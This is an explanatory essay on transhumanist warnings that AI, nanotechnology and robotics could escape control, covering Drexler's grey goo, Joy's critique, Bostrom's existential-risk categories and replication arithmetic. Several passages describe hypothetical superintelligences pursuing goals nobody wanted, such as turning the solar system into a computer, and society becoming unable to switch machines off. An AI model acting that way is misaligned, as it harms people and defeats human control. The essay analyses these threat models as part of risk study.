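# Transhumanist arguments that AI, nanotechnology and robotics could get out of control

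## What transhumanism is and which technologies its writers feared

Transhumanism is the view that people may and should use technology to overcome biological limits such as ageing and limited intelligence. The movement that holds this view grew up largely in California in the 1980s and 1990s around magazines, conferences and email lists. From the start, some of its writers, and some writers close to it, argued that the technologies they hoped for could also escape human control and destroy civilisation. They were mainly concerned about artificial intelligence (AI), robotics, and molecular nanotechnology, a proposed way of building objects atom by atom with programmable machines.

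The *Transhumanist FAQ* (Bostrom, 2003) defines transhumanism in two ways. It is a movement which holds that people can and should use reason to fundamentally improve the human condition, above all by developing technologies against ageing and for greater mental and physical capacities, and by making them widely available. It is also the study of the "promises, and potential dangers" of such technologies, and of the ethical questions they raise. By this definition, working out how nanotechnology might kill everyone is part of transhumanism. The project's furthest outcome would be the "posthuman", a being whose basic capacities exceed ours by so much that we would no longer clearly call it human.

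### The organisations and the authors

Four small organisations produced most of the warnings. Eric Drexler, an engineer, and Christine Peterson formed the Foresight Institute in 1986 to prepare society for molecular nanotechnology. Drexler's *Engines of Creation*, published that year, was the first book-length account of the technology. The institute later wrote safety guidelines for developers, which Peterson presented in the institute's press release *Drexler calms fears of runaway replicators* as preparation for "the unprecedented power of molecular machine systems". The institute describes Drexler as a co-founder who no longer has any association with it.

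Max More, a philosopher, and T. O. Morrow published the first issue of *Extropy* magazine in 1988, in fifty copies, and founded the Extropy Institute, which ran from 1992 to 2006. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who knew several members, wrote in *The Extropian Creed* (2000) that the Extropians wanted to push ahead with every kind of technology as fast as possible, and that the vast majority were radical libertarians who would abolish most or all of government. More took a milder position in *Principles of Extropy* (2003), writing that "careful and cautious development of powerful technologies makes sense", though he warned in the same sentence against stifling progress.

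Nick Bostrom, a philosopher who later worked at Oxford, and David Pearce, a British utilitarian thinker, founded the World Transhumanist Association in 1998. They wanted it to serve transhumanists of all political views and to give the subject some academic standing. The FAQ was one of the association's founding documents. The association renamed itself Humanity+ in 2008.

The Singularity Institute grew out of an email list run by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a young independent writer on AI. "Singularity" here means the point at which AI first exceeds human intelligence. According to Goertzel, the institute set out in 2000 to build a "seed AI", a program of moderate ability that could make itself smarter and smarter by rewriting its own code. The institute later became known for its warnings about superintelligent machines. By 2003 Bostrom was describing the "singularitarians" as people who insisted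 that such machines must also have ethical sense. The institute is now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.

More and Bostrom accepted the label "transhumanist". More wrote the first definition of the word in its modern sense, and Bostrom co-founded an association with the word in its name. Yudkowsky belonged to the Extropian circle. Two older authors got the label mostly from other people. Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, wrote *Mind Children* (1988) and *Robot* (1999), and Ray Kurzweil, an inventor, wrote *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999). Goertzel lists both among the well-known names behind the Extropian movement, and Metanexus' *H+: True Transhumanism*, a reply to a critic, also calls them transhumanists.

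Moravec is unusual among the writers who warned about robots, because he expected robots to succeed human beings and did not seem to object. In a 1993 interview that Goertzel quotes, he said people would be "left behind like the second stage of a rocket". Goertzel thought Moravec was playing devil's advocate. But some of the bleakest predictions in this literature, including forecasts of human extinction, come from writers who did not sound troubled by them.

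Goertzel puts Drexler on the same list as Moravec and Kurzweil. But the journalist Colin Macilwain wrote in *Nature* in June 2000 that transhumanists had "quickly seized on" Drexler's ideas, in a passage that the economist Robin Hanson reproduced on a mailing list (Hanson 2000, *Nature defines "transhumanist"*). That description makes Drexler a source for the movement but not necessarily a member, which fits his institute's focus on nanotechnology rather than human enhancement. Either way, the transhumanist argument about runaway machines owes a great deal to him.

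Bill Joy, co-founder and chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, did not accept the transhumanist label. *Why the future doesn't need us* (Joy, 2000), published in *Wired* magazine in April 2000, traced his unease to the autumn of 1998, when he met Kurzweil in a hotel bar and received part of Kurzweil's forthcoming book. Joy felt sure that Kurzweil was understating the dangers. He also disliked the idea of people moving their minds into machines, and wrote that if they did, "our humanity may well be lost". He insisted that he was no Luddite, but his call to give up some lines of research set off a long dispute.

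Yet Joy took much of his evidence from the people he was criticising. His account of machines overrunning the biosphere comes from Drexler, and that of robots crowding people out comes from Moravec. The two sides also talked to each other. In *Existential Risks*, Bostrom (2002) thanked Joy for discussions that had improved the paper. Bostrom had presented an early version at a Foresight Institute gathering in April 2001.

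### Assemblers, replicators and superintelligence

An assembler is Drexler's proposed molecular machine for building things. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, a technical survey, reproduces his picture of it as a box with a stubby robot arm about a hundred atoms long. Behind the box, a device reads a tape of instructions and sends mechanical signals that move the arm and change the tool at its tip. Conveyors bring up molecules, some for energy and some for building material. The arm moves each piece into place on the unfinished object, and a chemical reaction bonds it there. Drexler expected the work to go fast, since a fast enzyme already handles almost a million molecules a second without any conveyors.

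Bostrom compared the assembler to the ribosome, the part of a living cell that reads genetic instructions and joins amino acids into proteins. While a ribosome makes only proteins, an advanced assembler could make almost any chemically stable structure, including another assembler. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* quotes Drexler as writing that assemblers "will not be able to build everything that could exist". Nobody has built an assembler yet. In 2003 Bostrom reported that a common guess among enthusiasts was that the first would be built in 2018, give or take a decade.

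A replicator is any machine, organism or program that makes copies of itself, such as a bacterium or a computer virus. An assembler is a replicator only when it has the instructions and materials to build another assembler, and most of the fear is about that ability to self-replicate. *Nanotechnology pioneer slays 'grey goo' myths* (2004) reports a later paper in which Drexler argued that large-scale molecular manufacturing does not need self-replicating machines. The fear is much older than nanotechnology. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* cites writers in every decade since the 1910s who worried that self-copying machines might get out of control or displace biological life.

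Bostrom defined a superintelligence as an intellect far better than the cleverest people at almost everything, from dealing with others and judging wisely to doing original science. A program that beats everyone only at chess does not qualify. A weak superintelligence is a human-level mind that runs faster, such as an "upload", a computer copy of a particular person's brain, running at a thousand times the speed of the original. A strong superintelligence would be better in kind, as a human mind is better than a dog's, since speeding up a dog's brain would not make it human. Bostrom admitted that the line between the two might not be sharp.

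### Why these technologies went together

Joy grouped genetics, nanotechnology and robotics as GNR, and counted intelligent machines under robotics. He contrasted them with the nuclear, biological and chemical weapons of the twentieth century. He argued that one self-replicating robot or organism can become many, whereas a bomb goes off only once. Nuclear weapons had required rare materials and closely guarded information, at least for a time, and biological and chemical weapons programmes had tended to need large-scale operations. The new technologies would need neither large facilities nor rare materials, so knowledge alone would put mass destruction within reach of small groups. Government laboratories had developed the older weapons for military use, but companies were developing GNR for profit, which gave them every reason to continue and little reason to publicise the dangers.

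The transhumanists also feared these technologies because they are general-purpose. An assembler could make nearly anything, and a superintelligence could work on nearly any problem, including how to invent the next technology. The same device could remove tumours from healthy tissue or build weapons. Each technology would speed up the others. Bostrom expected superintelligence to make progress in nanotechnology much faster, and nanotechnology to make uploading much easier. Joy expected that by about 2030, electronics built from single molecules would produce computers a million times as powerful as the personal computers of 2000, enough for the robots that Moravec and Kurzweil imagined.

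The technologies Joy grouped together have less in common than he suggested. His main criterion, self-replication, fits engineered organisms and nanomachines well. But Joy, who had worked on computer networks for 25 years, thought that runaway copying there would at worst disable a machine or take down a network. To include robots, he added that once one intelligent robot exists, it is "only a small step" to a robot species that makes improved copies of itself, but he did little to defend that claim. Bostrom's fear of superintelligence does not depend on copying. A single machine with enough ability and the wrong goal would be dangerous, and safeguards against replication would not help.

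### Existential risk

Bostrom gave transhumanists the term "existential risk" for the scale of disaster they had in mind. He defined it as a risk whose bad outcome would either wipe out intelligent life that began on Earth or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". He reached this definition by sorting risks by scope, the number of people at risk, and intensity, how badly each would suffer. People can recover from an "endurable" harm or find ways to cope with it, while a "terminal" harm either kills them or, like a life sentence in prison, permanently cripples their prospects.

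| Scope | Endurable | Terminal |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Personal | A stolen car | A fatal car crash |
| Local | A recession in one country | Genocide |
| Global | Thinning of the ozone layer | Existential risk, for instance replicators that destroy the biosphere |

A third dimension of risk is probability, by which Bostrom meant subjective probability, the best estimate people can make with what they know. He therefore counted the first atomic test as an existential risk, because some of the physicists had worried that it might ignite the atmosphere and they could not yet be certain that this was impossible, as we now know it was. He estimated the probability of all existential disasters together at 25 per cent or more.

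The second half of the definition is less neutral than the first. Bostrom measured humanity's potential by whether it reaches a good posthuman condition. He sorted the possible disasters into "bangs" (sudden extinction), "crunches" (human life goes on but never becomes posthuman), "shrieks" (a posthuman world arrives but realises only a narrow part of what would have been desirable) and "whimpers" (a posthuman civilisation slowly loses everything we value). A world of contented people who never moved beyond their present biology would count as a crunch, and so as an existential disaster. On this definition, a permanent ban on a technology could itself be an existential disaster. Someone who does not share the transhumanist aim can accept everything Bostrom wrote about extinction and still reject this half of the definition.

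### Four senses of "out of control"

Bostrom's categories describe outcomes, not how people lose control. Writers in this debate use "out of control" for four different failures, and evidence about one is often of little use in judging the others.

In an accident, the technology does harm that nobody intended. The famous imagined case is grey goo, in which self-replicating machines escape and consume the living world. Bostrom also cites a real, much smaller case. Australian researchers trying to design a contraceptive virus for pest control altered the mousepox virus and produced a strain that killed all unvaccinated mice and half of the vaccinated ones.

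In deliberate misuse, the technology does exactly what its user wants. Bostrom's example is a person who maliciously releases nanomachines built to destroy the biosphere. He considered this a greater danger than an accident. Careful engineers can make an accident very unlikely, for instance by making the machines depend on a chemical that does not occur in nature, but these precautions don't stop someone who wants the disaster. Bostrom also worried that the first superintelligence might serve only its programmers or the company that commissioned it. Almost everyone else would then have lost control of the future, even though the machine itself was under control.

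A machine can also pursue goals that people did not want, without malice or rebellion. Bostrom imagined people asking a superintelligence to solve a mathematical problem. The machine complies by converting the whole solar system into one enormous computer, killing the person who posed the problem. Its builders had mistakenly let a subordinate goal become the supreme one.

The last failure is competition that no participant can stop. It can happen even if every machine works properly and no one wants the result, because whoever holds back loses. Joy quotes Moravec's example from natural history. South America was once full of marsupials, including pouched equivalents of rats, deer and tigers. When the Isthmus of Panama rose and joined the continents, slightly more efficient mammals from the north eliminated almost all of the southern marsupials within a few thousand years. Moravec thought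 that robot industries in a completely free market would do the same to people, by bidding up the price of matter, energy and space until people could not afford to live.

Moravec added that governments could tax the robots and support people comfortably, perhaps for a long time. Bostrom, who described a similar process among posthuman minds, pointed out that a society that taxes its most productive members to protect the others will lose ground to societies that do not. Taxation could therefore stop the race only if a single authority governed all the competitors.

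Joy found a more gradual form of the same failure in a passage quoted in Kurzweil's book. It describes people handing decisions over to machines because the machines' decisions bring better results, until society is too complex to run without them and switching them off would amount to suicide. The passage was by Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber, whose bombs killed three people. Joy called Kaczynski's acts murderous but thought this reasoning needed an answer.

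The four failures can contribute to one another. Bostrom pointed out that engineers could in principle use nuclear technology only for power stations, with no chance of destroying the planet. But rivalry between states led to large arsenals on hair-trigger alert and the risk of an accidental war. He expected that military pressure could make nanotechnology dangerous in the same way. Engineers would then know how to prevent an accident, but competition would keep them from doing it.

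## The general argument for catastrophe

The warnings about escaped replicators, engineered plagues and superintelligent machines share most of their reasoning. Joy and Bostrom between them supplied all the steps, though neither listed them. The argument has six premises and a conclusion.

1. Molecular nanotechnology, engineered pathogens and machines more intelligent than people are feasible, and someone will build them if research continues.
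2. These technologies amplify themselves. Replicators make copies and intelligent machines design better machines, so a small release or a small mistake can have worldwide effects.
3. Small groups could use them, because they need neither rare materials nor large factories.
4. Attack becomes possible before defence.
5. One failure may be final, so people cannot learn to manage the danger by trial and error.
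6. Bans leak.

Therefore, unless people prepare protections in advance, a disaster from which humanity cannot recover is likely sooner or later.

### Which premises carry the weight

The argument depends most on the claims that the means of attack will arrive before defences and that failure may be final. With working defences from the start, attacks would fail even if thousands of people owned dangerous replicators. If the first disaster left most people alive, governments could respond to it as they did to Chernobyl or past epidemics.

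Bostrom wrote that a destructive nanomachine "seems considerably easier to develop" than a worldwide defence against it. From this he inferred a period of vulnerability between the arrival of a dangerous technology and that of an adequate defence. The idea is plausible, since a defender has to stop every design everywhere and an attacker needs only one to work once. But Bostrom offered no calculation, and later in the same paper he listed the relative difficulty of the defence among the questions people could only guess at.

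People usually handle a hazard by seeing what happens, limiting the damage and learning from it. Bostrom pointed out that nobody can do this after an extinction. He added that our institutions and moral habits developed in response to smaller dangers, and that every country benefits when one country reduces a global risk, so each has a reason to leave the expense to others. These points hold for a terminal disaster once it arrives, but they leave open whether smaller disasters would come first and serve as warnings. The mousepox accident, which killed only mice, was such a warning. Bostrom answered that we cannot wait for a demonstration, because it "might itself be the end". That is a good answer if the first escaped replicator would consume the biosphere, but a weaker one if engineers would first go through years of feeble and faulty versions.

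The argument needs the feasibility premise, although the premise proves little on its own. Physicists Joy talked to after a 1989 conference convinced him that nanotechnology might not work, or at least not soon. But in the summer of 1999 the physicist Brosl Hasslacher told him that electronics built from single molecules had become practical, and Joy concluded that the breakthrough to assemblers was quite likely within twenty years. No assembler appeared in that time, and molecular electronics had been a weak reason to expect one, because its molecules switch currents rather than build things.

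The premise about small groups matters for deliberate misuse but much less for superintelligence, where a single rich laboratory that gave its machine the wrong goals would be enough to cause a catastrophe. The premise about bans matters because of the others. Bostrom noted that imperfectly enforceable rules may be all we need for ozone-destroying chemicals, but a single breach could be terminal with a replicator that can survive in the wild.

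### Knowledge-enabled mass destruction

Joy used the term "knowledge-enabled mass destruction", as distinct from weapons of mass destruction, for the danger that knowledge alone would arm small groups. The new technologies would need no rare materials and would be harder to police than nuclear weapons. Inspectors could detect atomic tests, measure radioactivity, and more or less separate civilian nuclear work from military work. Joy saw no such division in genetics, nanotechnology and robotics, where the same research leads to both medicines and weapons.

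He also warned that the step to uncontrolled self-replication might come suddenly, as the cloning of a mammal had, whereas the last step in the Manhattan Project, building and testing the bomb, was large and hard. He added that people who are not suicidal might also want to use these weapons, because a nanotechnological device could be built to affect only one region or one genetically distinct group.

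The mousepox case shows how hard it can be to contain such knowledge. Bostrom observed that the researchers quickly published their work in the open scientific literature. He also imagined designs for dangerous replicators circulating on the internet before anyone had an assembler to build them.

Still, Joy's claim that "knowledge alone" would be enough is too strong. Verdoux (2009), in *Transhumanism, Progress and the Future*, quotes the philosopher Mark Walker, who argues that the American prohibition of alcohol failed because the knowledge and equipment for brewing were everywhere. (Verdoux is an earlier name of the philosopher Émile Torres, who later became a sharp critic of transhumanism.) By the same reasoning, a published design is dangerous only to the extent that people can get the equipment to use it. Assemblers would remove that limit once somebody had made the first one, because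 each could build another. In genetics the limit was already weakening by 2009, when Verdoux reported that amateur "biohackers" were experimenting with DNA.

### The arithmetic of many actors

A dangerous tool does nothing until someone uses it, through what Torres (2016), in *Agential Risks*, calls "error or terror". So the risk depends partly on how many people have the tool. Suppose that 1,000 groups could each cause a catastrophe, and that each has a chance of 1 in 10,000 of doing so in any given year. If the groups are independent, the chance that at least one of them does it is

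1 − (1 − 1/10,000)^1,000 ≈ 0.095,

or about 9.5 per cent a year. Any one group would take 10,000 years on average to cause a catastrophe. All of them together would take about ten, and the odds of disaster would pass one half in the seventh year.

In this calculation, the risk also depends heavily on how long the period of vulnerability lasts. At this rate, a three-year gap between attack and defence carries a 26 per cent risk, and a thirty-year gap carries a 95 per cent risk.

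But groups are rarely independent. Perhaps only a world war would drive any of them to use the weapon, and then all of them would use it. If the yearly chance of such a war is 1 in 10,000, the yearly risk from all 1,000 groups together is also 1 in 10,000. The groups may also share a technical obstacle. Suppose there is a one in ten chance that the weapon can work, and that if it can, each group has a 1 in 1,000 chance of using it each year. The average chance per group is still 1 in 10,000. The risk in the first year is 6.3 per cent, not far below the original figure, but the total risk over any number of years can never exceed 10 per cent, because there is a nine in ten chance that the weapon cannot work.

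| Assumption | Risk in one year | Risk in ten years |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000 independent groups, 1 in 10,000 each | 9.5% | 63% |
| The same groups, but all act in the same year or none does | 0.01% | 0.1% |
| One chance in ten that the weapon works; if so, 1 in 1,000 each | 6.3% | 10% |
| 1,000 independent groups, 1 in 10 million each | 0.01% | 0.1% |
| 1 million independent groups, 1 in 10 million each | 9.5% | 63% |

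The last two rows partly support Joy's fear of small groups. If enough groups gain access, even a tiny chance that each one causes a catastrophe adds up to a large total risk. But the conclusion depends on whether that chance is 1 in 10,000 or 1 in 10 million, and nobody can tell which for something that has never happened.

### Bostrom's ranking

In 2002 Bostrom ranked the sudden disasters, or "bangs", roughly by how likely he thought each was to cause extinction:

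1. Deliberate misuse of nanotechnology
2. Nuclear war
3. The shutdown of a computer simulation in which we are living
4. Badly programmed superintelligence
5. A genetically engineered pathogen
6. Accidental misuse of nanotechnology (grey goo)
7. Something unforeseen
8. Physics disasters, such as an accelerator experiment that destroys the Earth
9. Natural disease
10. An asteroid or comet
11. Runaway global warming

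Bostrom offered the order as a basis for discussion, not a firm claim. Fourth place understates his concern about AI, because superintelligence also appears among the "shrieks", the posthuman worlds that fall far short of what was possible. He feared machines with mistaken goals or selfish owners, and also an uploaded person who improved their own mind too fast for anyone else to catch up. He thought a conventional war between people and robots of about human ability, as in films, was extremely unlikely.

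He thought the shrieks had a substantial probability. He thought "crunches", in which human life continues but never becomes posthuman, were much less likely than bangs. He took seriously the possibility of a "whimper", a slow loss of everything we value, in which evolution among posthumans favours minds that spend no time on anything we care about. He thought the threat of hostile aliens could be left to future generations.

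### Where the 25 per cent comes from

Bostrom gave no time frame for his figure of 25 per cent. He called anything lower "misguided" and thought the best estimate might be considerably higher. He described two ways to reach such a figure.

The direct way to estimate humanity's chance of survival is to give each possible disaster a probability, add the probabilities up and subtract the sum from one. Each probability must be the chance that this particular disaster is the one that destroys humanity; otherwise two risks of 60 per cent would add up to 120 per cent. Some risks can be estimated from records or calculations. Bostrom cited an estimate that a body at least a kilometre wide hits the Earth about once every half a million years. According to Joy, a revised calculation before the first atomic test put the chance of destroying the world at three in a million. Nanotechnology and superintelligence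 had no such record or calculation, so the direct method gave Bostrom an organised set of guesses.

The indirect argument for catastrophe starts from general facts rather than guesses about future machines. One such fact is that we see no sign of extraterrestrial civilisations. Some step between a lifeless planet and a civilisation that spreads through space must therefore be very improbable, and if that step is still ahead of us, we will probably fail at it. Bostrom admitted that the improbable step could just as well be in the past, such as the origin of life, and that the argument "cannot tell us very much" at present. Discovering independent life on another planet would make the argument much more worrying.

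Our survival so far is poor evidence that we are safe, because only people on planets that have escaped catastrophe are around to consider the question. This removes a reason for optimism but is not itself a reason for pessimism. The "doomsday argument" does offer one. It treats each of us as a random sample from everyone who will ever live, which makes it unlikely that we are among the very earliest, and so unlikely that a vast number of people will come after us. Bostrom thought that some of the conditions this argument requires did not hold in our case.

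He also suspected a "good-story bias", in which people find a future more plausible if it resembles films and novels. Few films end with sudden extinction and no heroes, so he thought correcting for the bias might raise estimates of the total risk. But the correction also counts against robot uprisings and grey goo, which make good stories.

None of these indirect grounds yields a number, so the 25 per cent figure is based mostly on the direct guesses. Bostrom called the figure his subjective opinion and added that even a probability of about 1 per cent would deserve serious attention, given what was at stake.

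Other authors' figures measure different things, so they do not settle the matter. Verdoux finds a rising trend in three estimates: the philosopher John Leslie's 30 per cent for extinction within 500 years, the astronomer Martin Rees's 50 per cent for this century, and President Kennedy's estimate of between a third and a half for nuclear war during the Cuban missile crisis. But Leslie's figure, spread evenly over five centuries, is about 7 per cent per century, and Kennedy was estimating the chance of a war, which humanity might have survived.

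Verdoux also counted 23 categories of existential risk in Bostrom's paper, compared with one or two before 1945. The 23 include four categories for "something unforeseen" and one for natural disease, which predates 1945. In *Rational Capitulationism* (Torres 2009), the same author concedes that defences might grow as fast as the dangers.

Recent estimates have the same weakness. The philosopher Toby Ord's estimate of a 1 in 6 chance of existential catastrophe in the next century still attracts criticism, including from Adam Becker, a science writer trained in physics, in *More Everything Forever*. Like Bostrom's, it is a considered judgement, since nobody can observe how often civilisations like ours end. Some defenders of the field are also unhappy with the current alarm. The astronomer Ćirković, who edited a book on global catastrophic risks with Bostrom, insists in *The penalty of Adams*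 (2026) that the study of existential risk is indispensable. But he calls it "unsupported nonsense" to infer that AI will exterminate us from the idea that it is the next step in evolution.

### Joy and Pascal's wager

If the probabilities are this uncertain, the argument has to rely largely on the size of the possible loss. Max More objected to this reasoning in the Extropy Institute's *Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future* (2000), his reply to Joy. Pascal argued that it is prudent to believe in God because belief requires little sacrifice and may bring an infinite reward. More thought Joy argued in the same way that we should relinquish, or deliberately give up, a technology because doing so requires little sacrifice and may prevent extinction. In More's view, both arguments are unfairly set up to favor their conclusions.

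The objection is easier to assess in symbols. Let p be the chance of extinction if research continues, q the chance if people try to relinquish it, L the loss, and C the cost of relinquishment. Then relinquishment is worthwhile only if

(p − q) × L > C.

Joy argued at length that p and L are large. In reply, More argued that q is no smaller than p, because a worldwide agreement has practically no chance. A partial agreement, he said, would make q larger by disarming responsible people. He also thought C was enormous, since it includes everyone who will die of diseases that the technologies could have cured. He described ageing and death as a "serial extinction" already under way.

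More was right that a large danger does not by itself justify a particular remedy, but the comparison with Pascal is unfair in one respect. Pascal's argument needs an infinite reward because it is meant to work however unlikely God is. Joy quoted Leslie's 30 per cent, and Kurzweil's view that we have "a better than even chance of making it through". Risks of that size are worrying even if the stakes are finite. More's charge would better fit someone who demanded great sacrifices to avoid a one-in-a-billion danger.

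The two men also valued different things. More said that even if relinquishment improved our odds of survival, it would not necessarily be the most ethical choice, because he found mere survival "ethically and spiritually inadequate", a view that did not depend on the size of the risk.

### Does the definition favour development?

Bostrom's definition of existential disaster includes any permanent failure to become posthuman, even through "technological arrest", in which the transition turns out to be too difficult. He concluded that technology gives us some chance of avoiding existential disaster, and that our chances without it would be "nil".

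This follows from the definition and needs no evidence that technology is safe. The comparison changes if we count only extinction, because by Bostrom's account there were probably no significant existential risks before the mid-twentieth century, apart from rare impacts from space. A species that stayed on Earth would still die out eventually, and Joy accepted that people will almost certainly have to leave within five billion years. That is a reason to develop the technology at some point, but it gives us little reason to hurry.

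Bostrom also considered a stricter reading, in which a good future must include as many as possible of the people now alive. Under that condition, even a smooth transition eighty years from now would be a major existential risk, because almost all of those people would be dead by then. He called the condition loaded and did not settle whether it holds.

The definition probably adds little to the 25 per cent, since Bostrom thought crunches unlikely and advised readers not to let crunches dominate their thinking. The definition matters much more when someone proposes a permanent ban, because it puts the ban in the same category as the disaster the ban would prevent.

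*Democratising Risk*, a critique of the field, calls this outlook the "techno-utopian approach" and objects that it creates an overwhelming duty to secure one particular future, even by "exceptional actions". Bostrom's paper gives this worry some basis, since it defends a pre-emptive strike, as a last resort, on a country that refuses to regulate assemblers. But the danger in his example is the destruction of the biosphere, which nearly everyone would count as a disaster.

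Torres (2015), in *Problems with Defining an Existential Risk*, notes that an anarcho-primitivist might say we would reach our potential by going back to hunting and gathering, and that no fact could settle the dispute. Removing the word "potential" creates other problems. If existential risk simply means the extinction of *Homo sapiens*, then our gradual evolution into a wiser and kinder species counts as a catastrophe. Bostrom's wording, on the other hand, can exclude what seems to be a catastrophe. If a religious extremist became the first upload, the upload's copies might kill everyone and then build a magnificent civilisation. Intelligent life from Earth would have survived and fulfilled its potential, so this would not count as an existential disaster. Replacement by Moravec's robot successors might not count either, for the same reason.

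Torres proposed counting harm to the present population or to any future population "that we care about". This handles both cases, but it makes the definition depend explicitly on who "we" are. Cotton-Barratt and Ord (2015), in *Existential Risk and Existential Hope*, define existential catastrophe by a loss of expected value, which also requires a judgement about what is valuable. The argument from the six premises doesn't need either definition, since it can rest on the danger of extinction alone.

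### Transhumanism as an ideology of risk

In 2009 Verdoux criticised transhumanism's belief in progress while still supporting the movement. Kurzweil had suggested that protective nanomachines could stop grey goo. Verdoux replied that this would only restore, at great expense, the safety we have today, when there is no grey goo. Verdoux accepted that the transhumanist programme would make self-destruction more likely, but endorsed it because the alternatives, in Verdoux's view, would be even more dangerous. Bans, for example, might drive research underground. This position is coherent, but it depends on comparing two risks that nobody has measured.

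Steve Fuller, a sociologist sympathetic to transhumanism, complained in an essay for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies that Bostrom's idea of risk is "rather un-transhumanist in spirit". Bostrom treats risk only as a threat, whereas Fuller sees it as an opportunity. Fuller thought a disaster that killed a large part of humanity was much more likely than one that killed everyone, and argued that people should redesign the world as if some disasters had already happened. For example, American planners helped to create the internet because they wanted scientists to be able to keep communicating after an attack, which never came.

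The example supports preparation, which Bostrom also wanted, but not taking a risk that might leave no survivors to benefit. The peaceful end of the Cold War is not good evidence that such gambles are safe, because nobody would be writing about it if it had ended badly. Fuller conceded that people who did not survive a great technological change might not share the survivors' view that it had been worthwhile.

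In *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2024), Gebru and Torres use "TESCREAL", their acronym for a group of movements that includes transhumanism and Extropianism. They argue that the values behind the race to build human-level AI descend from Anglo-American eugenics. They also argue that talk of "safety" and "benefiting humanity" helps companies avoid accountability while their systems harm marginalised groups and concentrate power. They want researchers to build systems for defined tasks, for which people can develop safety protocols.

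The early literature gives some support to the charge that these arguments have roots in eugenics. Bostrom lists "dysgenic" pressures among his possible crunches, on the theory that less intelligent people may have more children, although he immediately adds that the process would be too slow to matter and that IQ scores have been rising. Brennan, in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, questions whether the label is informative when the beliefs it covers are so loosely connected. Even if the history is accurate, it does not settle whether the ideas are true. If a small group could build a pathogen that kills everyone, the history of eugenics would not make it less dangerous. The charge has more force against the transhumanists' picture of a good future, which depends on their values.

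In *More Everything Forever*, Becker (2025) attacks the visions of technology billionaires such as Elon Musk and Jeff Bezos, in which trillions of people live in space, practically immortal and served by superintelligent machines. He argues that there is no good evidence for these visions and that they are about an oligarchy's power rather than preparing for the future. Ćirković calls the book a hostile, ideological pamphlet and replies that no future, including one Becker would like, is possible unless we manage existential risks. That is true, but it does not establish which risks are real or answer the complaint that rich men use speculative dangers and hopes to justify their own power.

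Ćirković also disputes the evolutionary argument behind much of the fear. He points out that new forms of life often leave the old ones in place. Bacteria did not disappear when more complex cells evolved, and birds prospered alongside mammals. Superior newcomers therefore need not exterminate their predecessors, although they sometimes do, as in Moravec's example of the South American marsupials. We can't tell from these examples which case ours would resemble.

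## Self-replicating machines and grey goo

Bostrom put deliberate misuse of nanotechnology first in his list of sudden disasters and a nanotechnology accident sixth. Both fears go back to an argument in Drexler's *Engines of Creation* (1986) that machines able to copy themselves could outgrow living things and replace them.

### Drexler's argument

A bacterium is a collection of molecular machines that takes in material from its surroundings and builds another bacterium, so self-copying machines of that size are possible. Evolution can only modify what already works, but engineers with assemblers would not have that limit. Drexler thought they could use materials such as diamond to design replicators that are tougher than any bacterium, eat more kinds of food and collect energy more efficiently. Such replicators might displace natural organisms, because whatever gathers resources and copies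 itself fastest in nature tends to take over.

*Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators, with Public Policy Recommendations* (Freitas, 2000) quotes two examples from Drexler before testing them. Artificial "plants" with leaves no more efficient than the solar cells of 1986 could crowd out real plants and cover the land with inedible foliage. Artificial "bacteria" that eat anything could spread like pollen on the wind and "reduce the biosphere to dust in a matter of days". The replicators need not be grey or gooey. Drexler wanted the name "grey goo" to suggest that a machine could outcompete all life and still be less interesting than crabgrass.

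The weak step in the grey goo argument is the assumption that one tiny device could do all at once what assemblers could do separately. The solar cells of 1986 already collected light better than leaves, but they displaced no plants because they were made in factories and could not copy themselves. A replicator in the wild would have to carry its own factory and supply it with whatever it found there.

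### One copy every thousand seconds

*Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* reproduces Drexler's worked example of a replicator made of a billion atoms, although he thought it would need fewer than 150 million. If the machine adds a million atoms a second, it finishes a copy in 1,000 seconds, or about 17 minutes, which is roughly as fast as some bacteria replicate.

Ten hours is 36,000 seconds, so one machine working alone would make 36 copies. But every copy also makes copies. The population therefore doubles every 1,000 seconds, and after ten hours it is

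2^36 = 68,719,476,736,

or about 68 billion. This is less alarming than it sounds. If the average atom weighs as much as a carbon atom, all 68 billion machines together weigh about 1.4 milligrams. The trouble comes soon afterwards. At the same rate they would weigh a tonne after about 18 hours and would outweigh the Earth after about 38.

Nobody thinks the second of those things could happen, and Drexler pointed out that the bottle of chemicals in his example would run dry long before. The calculation is useful mainly for estimating warning time. Replicators that consumed the biosphere would consume half of it in the last doubling. Ten doublings before the end, less than three hours earlier, they would have consumed only a thousandth. Whether anyone could stop them depends on what slows their growth, and on whether it slows early enough for people to notice.

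### Food, distance and energy

Robert Freitas, then a research scientist at the nanotechnology company Zyvex, wrote his paper in the weeks after Joy's article appeared. He calls the danger "global ecophagy", meaning the eating of the world's ecosystems, and he begins with assumptions that favour the replicators. He takes the smallest machine that could plausibly digest every kind of living matter, about 70 million atoms, and lets it copy itself in 100 seconds. If each new part starts work as soon as it is finished, the total mass after time t is

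M = M₀ × e^(t/τ),

where M₀ is the starting mass and τ is the replication time. Living things weigh about 5 × 10¹⁵ kilograms altogether and are about 23 per cent carbon. Turning all of that carbon into replicators, starting from a single one, takes 76 replication times, or about two hours. If each machine has to be complete before it starts work, it takes about three.

Most of Freitas's paper is about why this would not happen. Machines this small could travel only at about the speed of the wind, so from a single starting point they would need roughly a month to cover the globe. Replicators that can feed only at the edge of a spreading patch do not grow exponentially. Slow travel gives little protection against an attacker, though, who could release replicators in many places. With a million release points spread evenly over the Earth, covering the globe would take about 40 minutes.

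Raw materials also limit replication. The designs of the time used sulphur, which is scarce in living things and in rock, and waiting for enough of it could make replication up to 41 times slower. A careful designer could probably use less. Ordinary rock contains almost no usable energy, so the replicators would not consume the planet itself, as they do in some stories. Living matter would give them carbon and fuel, which is why Freitas worried about the biosphere in particular. He also noted that roads and tyres would be easier to consume because they are uniform and rich in energy, and that cars would carry the replicators from one road to the next.

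Plants could grow back faster than very slow replicators consumed them. Freitas estimated that replicators would have to remove between 0.4 and 10 per cent of the world's living matter every year to outpace regrowth.

### Speed against heat

Freitas considered waste heat the most restrictive limit. Building things out of molecules releases energy, and building faster releases it faster. The Earth can shed the extra heat only by radiating it into space, and it must get hotter to radiate more. Fast replicators would therefore heat the planet, and if they were fast enough, they would boil or burn the material they consume.

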